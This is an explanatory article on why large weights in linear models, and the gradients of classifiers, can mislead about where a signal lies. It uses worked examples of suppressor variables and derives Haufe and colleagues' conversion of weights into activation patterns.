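# Interpreting linear model weights and classifier gradients as evidence of where a signal lies

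## What model weights are and what it means to locate a signal

A linear model makes a prediction by multiplying each input by a fixed number, called a weight, and adding up the results. A training procedure picks the weights so that the predictions fit past examples as well as possible. People often conclude from a large weight that the information about the predicted quantity is in that input, but this conclusion can be badly wrong. The same problem arises with gradients, which people interpret in much the same way for models more complicated than a weighted sum. Gradients measure how fast the output changes as each input changes.

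Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of a surgeon who has to remove brain tissue without damaging a certain function. Suppose the surgeon's only guide is a classifier trained to detect from brain recordings whether that function is active, with one weight for each recording site. If the surgeon avoids sites with large weights and cuts where the weights are near zero, the surgery could damage the function, because a site that carries the signal can have a small weight. The surgeon could also leave tissue that was safe to remove, because a site that carries none of the signal can have a large weight.

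A brain–computer interface turns brain activity into text or cursor movements for someone who cannot speak or move. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who used one at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences through it, and in formal tests it decoded his attempted speech with more than 99% word accuracy. For an engineer building such a device, it hardly matters which electrodes have large weights. If an electrode that picks up only heartbeat makes the text more accurate, the engineer should use it. Haufe and colleagues see no general reason why a model built for decoding should also show where in the brain a signal comes from, though they note that researchers often assume it does.

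### Features, targets and weights

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as a pixel, an electrode reading or a blood value. Neuroimaging researchers call it a "channel". The target is the quantity or label that the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die, where the patient's age is a feature and death is the target.

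The rest of the vocabulary fits into an invented example with four patients. Their blood values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and they stay in hospital for 2, 3, 5 and 6 days. Linear regression finds the straight line with the smallest total squared error, which here is

days = 0.5 + 1.4 × blood value.

The 1.4 is the weight. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* (Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual interpretation of a weight as the change in output to expect when the input increases by one unit. A model with several features has one weight for each, and each weight describes how the output changes when that feature changes and the others stay the same.

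Variance measures how spread out a variable is, as the average squared distance from the mean. It is 1.25 for the blood values and 2.5 for the days. Covariance measures whether two variables move together. It is calculated by multiplying each patient's blood value difference from the mean by their hospital stay's difference from the mean, then averaging over the patients. Here it is 1.75, which is positive because patients with high blood values tend to stay longer. Correlation is the covariance divided by the square roots of both variances, which removes the units and gives a number between −1 and 1, in this case 0.99. For many features, the covariance matrix is a square table of all their variances and covariances.

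With a single feature, the regression weight is the feature's covariance with the target divided by the feature's variance (1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4). The weight is zero exactly when the covariance is zero, so a non-zero weight correctly indicates that the feature and target vary together. This inference can fail with two or more features, because each weight then depends on how the features relate to each other as well as to the target.

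A feature's weight also depends on its units, but this is a separate and much smaller problem. If the laboratory had reported the blood values as 10, 20, 30 and 40, the weight would have dropped to 0.14 with no change in the patients. Analysts often standardise their features for this reason, rescaling each to a variance of 1. This makes the weights easier to compare, but a feature can still have a large standardised weight without carrying the signal.

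A linear classifier also computes a weighted sum, then applies a threshold to choose a label. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) uses the example of a classifier that predicts from a pattern of brain activity whether a person was looking at a picture of a cat or a dog. Suppose its only features are the activity x₁ and x₂ in two voxels (small cubes of brain tissue in a scan), and its score is 2x₁ − x₂. The weights are 2 and −1, and the classifier chooses "cat" if the score is above zero.

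The gradient of this score is also (2, −1). Raising x₁ by one unit raises the score by 2 from any starting point, so for a linear model the gradient and the weights are the same list of numbers. If a further step turns the score into a probability, the gradient of the probability is that list multiplied by a positive factor that varies from input to input, so the signs and relative sizes do not change.

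For a nonlinear model, the gradient varies from input to input. The score x₁ × x₂, for instance, has the gradient (1, 3) at the point x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, and the gradient (3, 1) at the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient of the class probability at an input to explain the classifier's decision on that input. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows by how much. They tried this on a classic dataset of 150 iris flowers, with a classifier that separates the species *Iris versicolor* from two others. Unlike a single set of weights for the whole dataset, the gradients could show both that the petals of one of the other species were too small for *versicolor* and that the petals of the other were too large.

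### Forward and backward models

All the models so far start from the measurements and arrive at the thing of interest. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues call these backward models, because they reverse the process that produced the data. For a single signal, a linear backward model has the form

ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ,

where the x's are the features, the w's are the weights, and ŝ is the model's estimate of the signal.

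A forward model runs the other way. It starts from the signal and describes each feature as some amount of that signal plus noise:

x₁ = a₁s + noise, x₂ = a₂s + noise, and so on.

The coefficients a₁, a₂, … make up the activation pattern. For example, electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp. A source in the brain produces an electrical signal, the tissue of the head conducts it outwards, and each electrode picks up some share of it. If a₁ is 3 and a₂ is 0, the signal reaches electrode 1 with a strength of 3 and does not reach electrode 2. "Noise" here includes both equipment faults and the activity of every brain process that the researcher is not studying.

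The a's describe where the signal shows up, and the w's describe how to recover it from the mixture. Haufe and colleagues point out that there is no general reason for the two lists to look alike. The weights have to amplify the signal and suppress the noise at the same time, and you can't tell from the size of one weight whether it is amplifying signal or suppressing noise.

In other literatures, forward models are also called encoding or generative models, and backward models are also called decoding or discriminative models. Neuroscientists usually reserve "encoding" and "decoding" for cases where the researcher already knows the signal, for example because the experiment determined which picture was shown.

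### Three questions about where a signal is

Even with a perfect model, "where is the signal?" is ambiguous because it can be a question about association, use or cause.

A feature is associated with the target if learning the feature's value can change the probabilities of the target's values. Otherwise, the two are independent. Correlation is the most familiar form of association, but not the only one. If a feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the target is always its square, their correlation is zero, although the feature determines the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) defines the set of all features that are not independent of the target. This set depends only on the data, not on any trained model.

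The formal requirement that goes with this question is the statistical association property. It applies to attribution methods, meaning any procedure that gives each feature a score for its importance; reading off the weights is the simplest of them. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues state it as an implication:

if the score of feature j indicates importance, then feature j and the target are not independent.

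Scores estimated from finite data are almost never exactly zero, so the definition concerns scores whose difference from zero is statistically significant. It doesn't require every associated feature to have a nonzero score, so a useless method that gives every feature zero would satisfy it. Haufe and colleagues therefore present the property as necessary but not sufficient for the purposes they discuss. The property also concerns each feature's association with the target separately.

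A model uses a feature if that feature influences its output. For a linear model, Wilming and colleagues take these to be the features with non-zero weights. They found a direct definition harder for more complex models and did not attempt one. Gradients are a common substitute. If the output changes when a feature changes slightly, the feature influences the output, at least near that input.

The causal question is which features cause the target or result from it. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, use a definition based on intervention, under which activity in a brain region causes a hand movement if forcing that activity to some level from outside would change what the hand does. How much researchers can infer about cause from an association depends on the experiment. Suppose they play tones in random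 order and record the brain afterwards. The brain activity cannot have caused the tones, and the random order rules out a common cause, so any feature associated with the tones is an effect of them. If they instead record the brain just before a person moves a hand, a feature associated with the movement may be one of its causes, or another process may have caused both.

Taken literally, the surgeon's question is causal in this sense, because cutting is an intervention. An activation pattern shows only which channels reflect the signal.

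The three questions can have different answers for the same feature. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that when two neighbouring voxels carry almost the same information, the fitting procedure may select one and ignore the other. The ignored voxel is associated with the target, but the model does not use it. A model can also put a large weight on a suppressor, a feature that helps only by cancelling noise in other features and that may have no association with the target. Finally, a model can use a feature that is associated with the target but does not cause it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues mention a genetic condition that affects behaviour. A model may well predict the condition from the behaviour, but a treatment that changed the behaviour would change the model's output without curing the condition.

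### Where people read weights and gradients as maps

Researchers have debated weights most actively in brain imaging, where the maps can be very large. *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers* uses 35,778 features, one for each connection between 268 brain regions. The study first converts the raw regression weights with a correction that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed. It then adds up the absolute values of the converted coefficients on each region's connections to find out how much that region contributes to a prediction.

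The surgeon's problem has a fairly close counterpart in medicine. *Interpretable surface-based detection of focal cortical dysplasias* presents a neural network that looks for small malformations of the cortex that cause epilepsy. These are hard to see on a scan, but surgeons can often remove them. The study used data from 1,015 participants at 22 epilepsy centres. For each patient, the software reports the predicted location of the lesion, its imaging features, and gradient-based scores for how much those features mattered to the classifier. Clinicians can check the predicted location against the results of surgery, but the scores are much harder to check. *Individualized lesion-symptom mapping using explainable artificial intelligence* uses the attributions themselves as a map of where damage to the brain's white matter affects cognition.

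Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) make the step from weights to gradients explicit for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They begin with a linear model and remark that it is "easy to see" that the size of each weight defines the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. They therefore draw the size of the gradient at each pixel as a picture, called a saliency map. They used these maps to locate objects in photographs, with a network trained only on image-level labels, and reached an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 competition whose winner reached 29.9%. But the justification for reading the maps as importance rests on the remark about linear models.

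The most recent setting is the inside of language models. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property of the text from a network's hidden activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The probe's features are the coordinates of a hidden layer, and researchers tend to read its weights as a direction in that layer along which a concept lies. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares the weight vectors of separately trained probes to study how moral concepts relate to each other. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses a probe to estimate a concept's direction, then adds that direction to the hidden activations to steer the model's behavior. Here too, association does not establish use, because a probe can succeed on information that the language model never uses, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language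 Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. Probing also involves two models, so "use by the model" can refer to the probe or to the network it was trained on.

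## Why a feature without the signal can get a large weight

The simplest example from Haufe and colleagues has two recording channels. One picks up the brain signal that the researcher is after, mixed with a strong heartbeat. The other picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal and d, for "distractor", is the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves exactly s, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The weights are equal in magnitude, although the second channel contains no signal.

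Suppose the signal is 1 in one experimental condition and −1 in the other, the heartbeat is 3 or −3, and all four combinations occur equally often.

| Signal s | Heartbeat d | x₁ = s + d | x₂ = d | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

No threshold on x₁ alone separates the two conditions, because the signal alternates between −1 and 1 as x₁ rises from −4 to 4. Using x₂ alone is no better than guessing, because it takes the values 3 and −3 equally often in both conditions. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ classifies every case correctly.

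The features can also be measurements taken at different times. Suppose a classifier recognises the brain's response to a stimulus from the activity just before and just after the stimulus. The change from before to after is very informative, so both features may get large weights. Someone who took a large weight to mean that a feature contains the signal would wrongly conclude that the brain activity was already specific to the stimulus before it arrived. According to Haufe and colleagues, two non-zero weights show only that at least one of the two features contains the signal.

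### How least squares arrives at the weights

When the squared error is as small as it can be, the errors have zero covariance with every feature, because otherwise a small change to some feature's weight would shrink them further. For two features, this condition amounts to two equations:

v₁w₁ + kw₂ = t₁

kw₁ + v₂w₂ = t₂

The v's are the variances of the features, k is the covariance between them, and t₁ and t₂ are their covariances with the target. For any number of features, the solution is

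w = Σ⁻¹t,

where t is the list of covariances with the target, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse, the matrix that undoes multiplication by Σ. If the features do not covary at all, each weight is just t/v, as in a regression with one feature. If they do covary, the inverse mixes them. With two features the weights are

w₁ = (v₂t₁ − kt₂) / (v₁v₂ − k²)

w₂ = (v₁t₂ − kt₁) / (v₁v₂ − k²).

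Suppose x₂ has no covariance with the target, so t₂ = 0. Its weight is then −kt₁ / (v₁v₂ − k²), which is zero only if k or t₁ is zero. So x₂ gets a nonzero weight whenever it covaries with a feature that covaries with the target. In the heartbeat table, v₁ = 10, v₂ = 9, k = 9, t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 0, so the weights are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem gives a second way to calculate the same weight. If we predict x₂ from the other features by least squares and then regress the target on the residual, the part of x₂ that those features leave unexplained, the slope is exactly the weight of x₂ in the full model. A weight therefore describes how the target relates to this residual, which can be very different from the feature itself.

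In the heartbeat example, the best prediction of x₂ from x₁ is 0.9x₁. The residual is

x₂ − 0.9x₁ = 0.1d − 0.9s.

The channel x₂ contains no signal, but its residual is mostly the signal with its sign reversed, because subtracting x₁ introduced the signal. The residual's covariance with the target is −0.9 and its variance is 0.9, so the weight of x₂ is −1. The residual for x₁ is x₁ − x₂, which is the signal itself, so its weight is 1.

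The weight of x₂ does not come from too little data or a bad fit. It would still be −1 with a million recordings, and a significance test would correctly find that it differs from zero.

### Twice the weight on the feature without the signal

Real noise rarely cancels exactly. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes could be imagined movements of the left and right hand. Both features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution within each class. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ in x₁ and not in x₂. Within each class the covariance matrix is

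| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| **x₂** | −0.30 | 0.15 |

The classifier is linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the inverse of this matrix by the difference between the class means. It is a special case of least squares, with numbers standing in for the class labels. The determinant of the matrix is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, and the difference between the means is (3, 0), so the weights are

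w₁ = 0.15 × 3 / 0.063 ≈ 7.1

w₂ = 0.30 × 3 / 0.063 ≈ 14.3.

Only the ratio of the two weights affects the decision, and here the feature that doesn't differ between the classes gets twice the weight of the one that does.

In the score x₁ + bx₂, 2 is the right value for b because it minimizes the noise. Since x₂ averages zero in both classes, the class means of the score stay at 1.5 and −1.5 for every b, and only the noise changes. Its variance is 1.02 − 0.60b + 0.15b², which is 1.02 at b = 0, 0.57 at b = 1, 0.42 at b = 2, and 0.57 again at b = 3.

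The accuracies follow from these variances. A threshold at zero lies 1.5 away from each class mean. With x₁ alone, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1.01, so the threshold is 1.49 standard deviations from each mean, which for a Gaussian variable gives an accuracy of 93.1%. With both features, the standard deviation is 0.65, the distance is 2.31 standard deviations, and the accuracy is 99.0%. Adding x₂ therefore removes about six out of seven errors. No classifier can do better for Gaussian classes with equal covariance, so the large weight on x₂ is correct for prediction.

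In data drawn from this model, Haufe and colleagues found that the correlation with the class label was 0.83 for x₁, 0.04 for x₂ and 0.92 for the classifier's score. The true correlation for x₂ is zero, so the 0.04 is due to chance in a finite sample.

The weights define a direction in the plane of the two features. The signal lies along the x₁ axis, and about 95% of the noise variance lies along the direction (1, −0.31), which slopes gently down from that axis. Weights chosen only to amplify the signal would point along the x₁ axis, almost parallel to the noise. The best weights point 63 degrees away from the signal, which puts them nearly at right angles (81 degrees) to the main direction of the noise.

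Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the general formula for this kind of problem. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only x₁ differs between the classes, then

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂.

The formula means that the classifier subtracts from x₁ the best linear guess at its noise given x₂, which is (c s₁/s₂)x₂. In the example above, c is −0.77 and s₁/s₂ is 2.61, so the suppressor's weight is twice the size of the weight on x₁. The suppressor has the larger weight whenever the size of c exceeds s₂/s₁. This cannot happen if x₂ is at least as noisy as x₁. It happens easily if x₂ has much less noise, because x₂ must then be scaled up more to cancel the noise in x₁. Wilming and colleagues plot data with noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, where the suppressor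 has the larger weight if the correlation is stronger than 0.79.

Part of the effect therefore comes from the features' scales, and standardising the features removes that part. In the hand-movement example, the weights become about 1.02 for x₁ and 0.44 for x₂. When one feature carries the signal and the other is a pure suppressor, the suppressor always has the smaller standardised weight, though the two weights can be very close.

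This protection disappears with more features. Suppose four channels each pick up the signal, the heartbeat and some independent noise, with each component equally strong across the four channels. A fifth channel picks up only the heartbeat, at the same strength as the others. The best score adds up the four channels and subtracts four times the fifth, so the weights are in the proportion 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4. The channel without the signal therefore has by far the largest weight in absolute value. Standardising hardly changes this if the heartbeat makes up most of the variance in every channel.

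### Small and reversed weights on features with the signal

A surgeon who assumes it is safe to cut where the weights are near zero can also be wrong, because those channels may still carry the signal. Haufe and colleagues note that it is easy to construct cases where most of the channels that carry the signal have zero weight, or where a large weight has the opposite sign to the channel's true response.

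Two features are enough for this. Let the signal s be 1 or −1, and let

x₁ = 2s + n₁

x₂ = s + n₂,

where the noise terms n₁ and n₂ are Gaussian with variance 1. Both features carry the signal, and both rise when it rises. A classifier that used only x₂ would be right 84% of the time, and one that used only x₁ would be right 97.7% of the time. The best weights for the pair depend on the correlation between n₁ and n₂:

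- If the correlation is 0, the weights are in the proportion 2 to 1 and the accuracy is 98.7%.
- If it is 0.5, they are in the proportion 1 to 0 and the accuracy is 97.7%.
- If it is 0.8, they are in the proportion 2 to −1 and the accuracy is again 98.7%.

Changing only the noise takes the weight of x₂ from positive to zero to negative, while the signal in x₂ stays the same.

When the noise correlation is 0.5, the best prediction of x₂ from x₁ is 0.5x₁. Subtracting this from x₂ removes all the signal and leaves only noise that does not help the classifier, so x₂ is redundant. When the correlation is 0.8, the best prediction is 0.56x₁. Subtracting this removes slightly more signal than x₂ contained, so the residual has a small amount of signal with the wrong sign. Using x₂ to cancel the noise in x₁ now helps the classifier more than subtracting some of the signal hurts it.

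A researcher who looked only at the weights in the last case would conclude that activity in x₂ falls when the signal rises. The accuracy is the same as in the first case, so it would not reveal the problem.

Redundancy causes a different kind of trouble when two features are nearly identical, which statisticians call collinearity. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4) would all give the same predictions, and the data could not favour any of them. In the formulas above, the denominator v₁v₂ − k² would be zero. With near copies there is a unique solution, but it depends heavily on small accidents of the sample. Shieh (2006), in *Suppression Situations in Multiple Linear Regression*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty:

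variance of the estimated weight = σ² / ((n − 1) v (1 − R²)).

Here σ² is the variance of the prediction errors, n is the number of examples, v is the feature's variance, and R² is the share of that variance that the other features explain. If they explain 99% of it, the variance of the weight is 100 times what it would be if they explained none of it, and the standard error is 10 times as large. Offsetting this takes 100 times as many examples.

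With enough data, a weight that is unstable because of collinearity will settle on a value, but that value may still be zero or have the wrong sign. This happens in the example with x₁ = 2s + n₁, where the weights are exact, not estimated. So weights that come out the same in a second sample can still mislead about where the signal lies.

### How statisticians came to define suppression

Statisticians and psychologists knew about this long before anyone mapped classifier weights. *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010) traces the idea to Mendershausen, who in 1939 described "clearing variates" that are unrelated to the outcome but related to its predictors. Horst introduced the term "suppressor variable" in 1941. He reasoned that most predictors have one component related to the outcome and another that is irrelevant to it. A variable that correlates only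 with the irrelevant component can suppress it, and Horst expected such a variable to get a negative weight in general. That holds when the shared noise has the same sign in both features. In the hand-movement example, the noise correlation is negative, so the suppressor's weight is positive.

In real data, a feature's correlation with the target is seldom exactly zero, but it can come close. Pandey and Elliott describe Walker's study of administrators' salaries at educational institutions. At private institutions, the administrators' level of education had a correlation of only 0.014 with salary. Yet adding it to the regression raised the share of salary variance explained from 22% to 36%, and its weight was negative. Interpreting that weight as the effect of education on pay would be the same kind of mistake as interpreting a heartbeat electrode's weight as evidence of brain activity.

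Later authors widened the term, and there are now three main types.

In classical suppression, which is Horst's case, the suppressor does not correlate with the target but correlates with another feature that does. The heartbeat channel is an example.

In negative suppression, a feature correlates positively with the target and with the other feature but gets a negative weight. Pandey and Elliott attribute this type to Lubin (1957). According to Friedman and Wall's *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression* (2005), Darlington defined a suppressor by this unexpected negative weight in 1968.

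In reciprocal suppression, which Conger introduced in 1974, both features correlate positively with the target but negatively with each other, and each increases the other's weight. Flipping the sign of one feature gives an equivalent case, in which the features correlate positively with each other but have opposite relations to the target. Pandey and Elliott cite an example of this with guilt and shame, from a study of aggression among more than 4,000 undergraduates. Guilt had a standardised weight of −0.13 alone and −0.23 with shame in the model, while the weight of shame rose from 0.10 alone to 0.21 with guilt.

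Friedman and Wall presented these types together by holding each feature's correlation with the target fixed and varying the correlation between the features. The table does this for two standardised features whose correlations with the target are 0.6 and 0.3. On its own, the first feature explains 36% of the target's variance and the second explains 9%.

| Correlation between x₁ and x₂ | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Variance explained | Type |
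|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 71% | Reciprocal suppression |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 38% | Redundancy |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 36% | Boundary |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | −0.24 | 39% | Negative suppression |
| 0.9 | 1.74 | −1.26 | 66% | Negative suppression |

The weight of x₂ changes sign when the correlation between the features equals the ratio of their correlations with the target, here 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The two correlations with the target are the same in every row, so an analyst who checked each feature separately would find no difference between the rows.

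Authors disagree about what counts as suppression, and the rows show how two definitions differ. Conger defines it as a feature having a standardised weight larger in size than its correlation with the target. Velicer (1978) defines it as the features together explaining more of the target's variance than the sum of what each explains alone, a sum that is 45% here. The row for 0.7 meets Conger's definition (0.76 is more than 0.6) but not Velicer's (39% is less than 45%), and the rows for −0.4 and 0.9 meet both. Shieh proved that every case that meets Velicer's definition also meets Conger's.

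Very strong correlations can produce surprising weights. *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022) presents software that generates random two-feature regressions and sorts them into Friedman and Wall's categories. In one of these regressions, the second feature has a correlation of 0.801 with the target but a standardised weight of −2.211. The two features have a correlation of 0.981 with each other and together explain 99.7% of the target's variance.

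Such a fit is somewhat suspicious in real data. Christensen, in *Comment by Christensen and Reply*, considers two features that are nearly identical and almost unrelated to the target, but which together predict it nearly perfectly. The prediction then depends entirely on the tiny difference between the features, which large weights of opposite sign magnify. If the features contain small measurement errors, that difference may be mostly error, and the good fit may be luck. Christensen knows of no way to check except by collecting more data, and would not be surprised if the fit failed to reproduce. With a heartbeat electrode, the cancellation at least has a known physical reason.

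Most of this literature is about prediction, and its practical advice is to keep suppressors. Pandey and Elliott warn against the common habit of discarding every variable that is not significantly correlated with the outcome, since this discards suppressors. Shieh showed that the standard automatic procedures, which add or remove variables one at a time, can also miss them. Keeping suppressors is good advice for someone who wants an accurate model, but following it makes the model more likely to contain features with large weights and no signal.

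### Suppressors, confounders and opposed effects

Correlations alone make suppression look like a paradox. Kim (2019), in *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables*, approaches it through causes instead, and so do Wilming and colleagues, who draw the classical case as

target → x₁ ← suppressor.

The target and the suppressor both influence x₁, and neither influences the other. This makes x₁ a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. The two causes of a collider can be independent overall but become dependent once you know the collider's value. Over all four rows of the heartbeat table, the heartbeat and the signal are independent. But in the two rows where x₁ is −2 or 2, they always have opposite signs, and in the two rows where x₁ is −4 or 4, they always have the same sign. A model with x₁ can therefore get information about the target from x₂, even though x₂ alone provides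 none.

A confounder has its arrows the other way round:

x₁ ← confounder → target.

A confounder influences both x₁ and the target, which creates an association between them even if neither affects the other. Unlike a classical suppressor, a confounder is associated with the target. Wilming and colleagues mention watermarks in image classification. If pictures of one class often have a watermark, a classifier can use it as a shortcut and may then do badly on new pictures that lack it.

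Measuring a feature's own association with the target separates a confounder from a classical suppressor. The weights do not separate them, since both kinds of feature can get large weights. The weight correction in the next section builds on this kind of measurement.

A suppressor can also make a model fragile, though for a different reason. The classifier for hand movements relies on a noise correlation of −0.77. If the correlation changed to 0.77 in a new recording session and the weights stayed the same, x₂ would add noise instead of removing it. Accuracy would fall from 99% to about 81%, below the 93% that x₁ gives alone.

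The word "suppressor" also has a different use, for causes whose effects cancel. Suppose more intelligent workers on an assembly line are better at spotting errors, which reduces the number of mistakes they make, but are also more easily bored, which increases it. If the two effects are equally strong, intelligence has no correlation with mistakes. Once boredom is in the regression, intelligence gets a negative weight, because only its effect through spotting errors remains. The heartbeat also has a non-zero weight without any correlation with the target, but it contaminates the measurement of the brain signal without affecting the signal itself, whereas intelligence does affect the number of mistakes.

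Error detection and boredom are mediators in this example, meaning variables through which a cause acts. Pandey and Elliott point out that researchers test for mediation and suppression with the same pair of regressions, one without the third variable and one with it. Researchers call the third variable a mediator if adding it shrinks the original feature's weight, and a suppressor if the weight grows or changes sign. By that test, boredom and the heartbeat channel are both suppressors, so the analyst needs to know how the data were generated to tell the two situations apart.

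## Converting weights into activation patterns

A linear model's weights describe how to recover a signal from the features, while an activation pattern describes how strongly each feature reflects that signal. Haufe and colleagues showed how to calculate the pattern using only the weights and some data on the features, so the method works on a model that someone else has trained.

For a model with one output, the idea is to run the model on the data, record its output ŝ for every example, and then reverse the problem by predicting each feature from ŝ:

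x₁ = a₁ŝ + noise, x₂ = a₂ŝ + noise, and so on.

Each of these is a regression with a single predictor (after subtracting every variable's mean), so its slope is a covariance divided by a variance:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ).

These slopes are the activation pattern. In the heartbeat example, the weights are 1 and −1, and the output in the four rows of the table is 1, 1, −1 and −1. The first channel is 4, −2, 2 and −4 in those rows, so its covariance with the output is (4 − 2 − 2 + 4)/4 = 1. The second channel is 3, −3, 3 and −3, so its covariance is (3 − 3 − 3 + 3)/4 = 0. The output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The heartbeat channel's weight is equal in magnitude to the other channel's, but its entry in the pattern is zero.

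The same numbers follow from the weights and the features' covariance matrix Σ. Since ŝ is a weighted sum of the features, its covariance with any one feature is the same weighted sum of that feature's covariances with all of them. In matrix form,

a = Σw / Var(ŝ).

The hand-movement classifier, whose weights are in the proportion 1 to 2, shows how this works. Here Σ has to cover both classes together. The class means of x₁ are 1.5 and −1.5, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to its variance of 1.02 within each class and gives 3.27. The other entries stay at −0.30 and 0.15. Multiplying by the weights gives

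3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

−0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.

The variance of the output is also 2.67, so the pattern is exactly (1, 0). When x₂ rises, it raises the output through its own weight, but x₁ tends to fall at the same time, which lowers the output. These effects cancel, so x₂ has no covariance with the output despite having the larger weight.

The pattern also corrects the opposite error, where a feature that carries the signal has a small or reversed weight. In the earlier example with x₁ = 2s + n₁ and x₂ = s + n₂, the ratio of the best weights was 2 to 1, 1 to 0 or 2 to −1, depending on the correlation between the two noise terms. The ratio in the pattern is 2 to 1 in all three cases, matching the coefficients of s in the two features. When the noise correlation is 0.5, the output is x₁, whose covariance is 5 with itself and 2.5 with x₂. The pattern value for x₂ is therefore half that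 for x₁, even though x₂ has a weight of zero.

### Computing a pattern in practice

*Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on analysing brain recordings over time, gives the activation pattern as cov(X)·w, where X is the table of recorded data and w is the weight vector. This formula omits the division by the output's variance. With one output, that division scales every entry by the same factor, so it doesn't change the signs or relative sizes of the entries, which are all that matter for locating the signal.

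With many features, it is easier to calculate each feature's covariance with the model's output directly. The study of brain connections mentioned earlier had 35,778 features, so their full covariance matrix has about 1.28 billion entries. Calculating the covariances with the output gives the same pattern and produces only 35,778 values.

Researchers outside brain imaging use the same formula. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) applies it to ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, with features that describe the structure of spongy bone. The study fits the model to several different parts of the data and computes a pattern from each fit. It then scales the patterns, which cover 728 features, to the same length before averaging them, so that no fit dominates because of its scale.

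Changing a feature's units so that its values become ten times larger divides its weight by ten but multiplies its entry in the pattern by ten. Entries are therefore easiest to compare when the features share a unit, as the voltages at different electrodes do.

### The theorem for any number of outputs

Some linear models have several outputs, each with its own list of weights. Let W be the matrix with one column of weights per output, and let C be the covariance matrix of the outputs. Haufe and colleagues call a forward model "corresponding" if its noise is uncorrelated with all the outputs. They proved that every linear model has exactly one corresponding forward model, provided that no output is a weighted sum of the others. Its patterns are the columns of

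A = ΣWC⁻¹.

To derive the formula, we write the forward model as x = Aŝ + noise and take the covariance of both sides with the outputs. The left side gives ΣW because the outputs are weighted sums of the features. The right side gives AC because the noise has no covariance with the outputs. So ΣW = AC, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the formula. Any corresponding forward model must therefore have this A. Such a model always exists, because if we define A by the formula and call the remainder noise, the covariance of that noise with the outputs is ΣW − AC, which is zero.

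Least squares leads to the same formula. In 2005, Parra and colleagues proposed finding the pattern that best reconstructs the data from the model's outputs, and Haufe and colleagues later showed that this pattern is also ΣWC⁻¹. Treating the problem as a regression lets a researcher add prior knowledge. For example, if the signal probably reaches only a few electrodes, a penalty on the size of the pattern's entries will push the small ones to zero.

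The noise in a corresponding forward model is generally different from the noise in the process that produced the data. For the hand-movement classifier, subtracting the part of the two features that the output explains leaves −2x₂ and x₂. The classifier multiplies these by 1 and 2, so they cancel in its output. But the output still contains some of the original noise, which makes up about 16% of its variance (0.42 out of 2.67). The corresponding forward model counts this noise as part of the signal because it is computed from the output, without using the target. The theorem therefore guarantees a unique pattern for a given set of weights, but not that the weights extracted the right signal.

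### As many outputs as features

If a model has as many outputs as features, W is square and the covariances drop out of the formula. The patterns are then the inverse of W's transpose, where the transpose is W with its rows and columns swapped. There is no noise term, because the outputs together contain everything in the features. Independent component analysis, which splits a recording into statistically independent sources, often uses a square W.

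Suppose a model of the two heartbeat channels has two outputs, x₁ − x₂ for the brain signal and x₂ for the heartbeat. The weights and patterns are:

| | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Pattern at x₁ | Pattern at x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain signal | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Heartbeat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The heartbeat output uses only the second channel, but its pattern correctly shows that the heartbeat is present in both.

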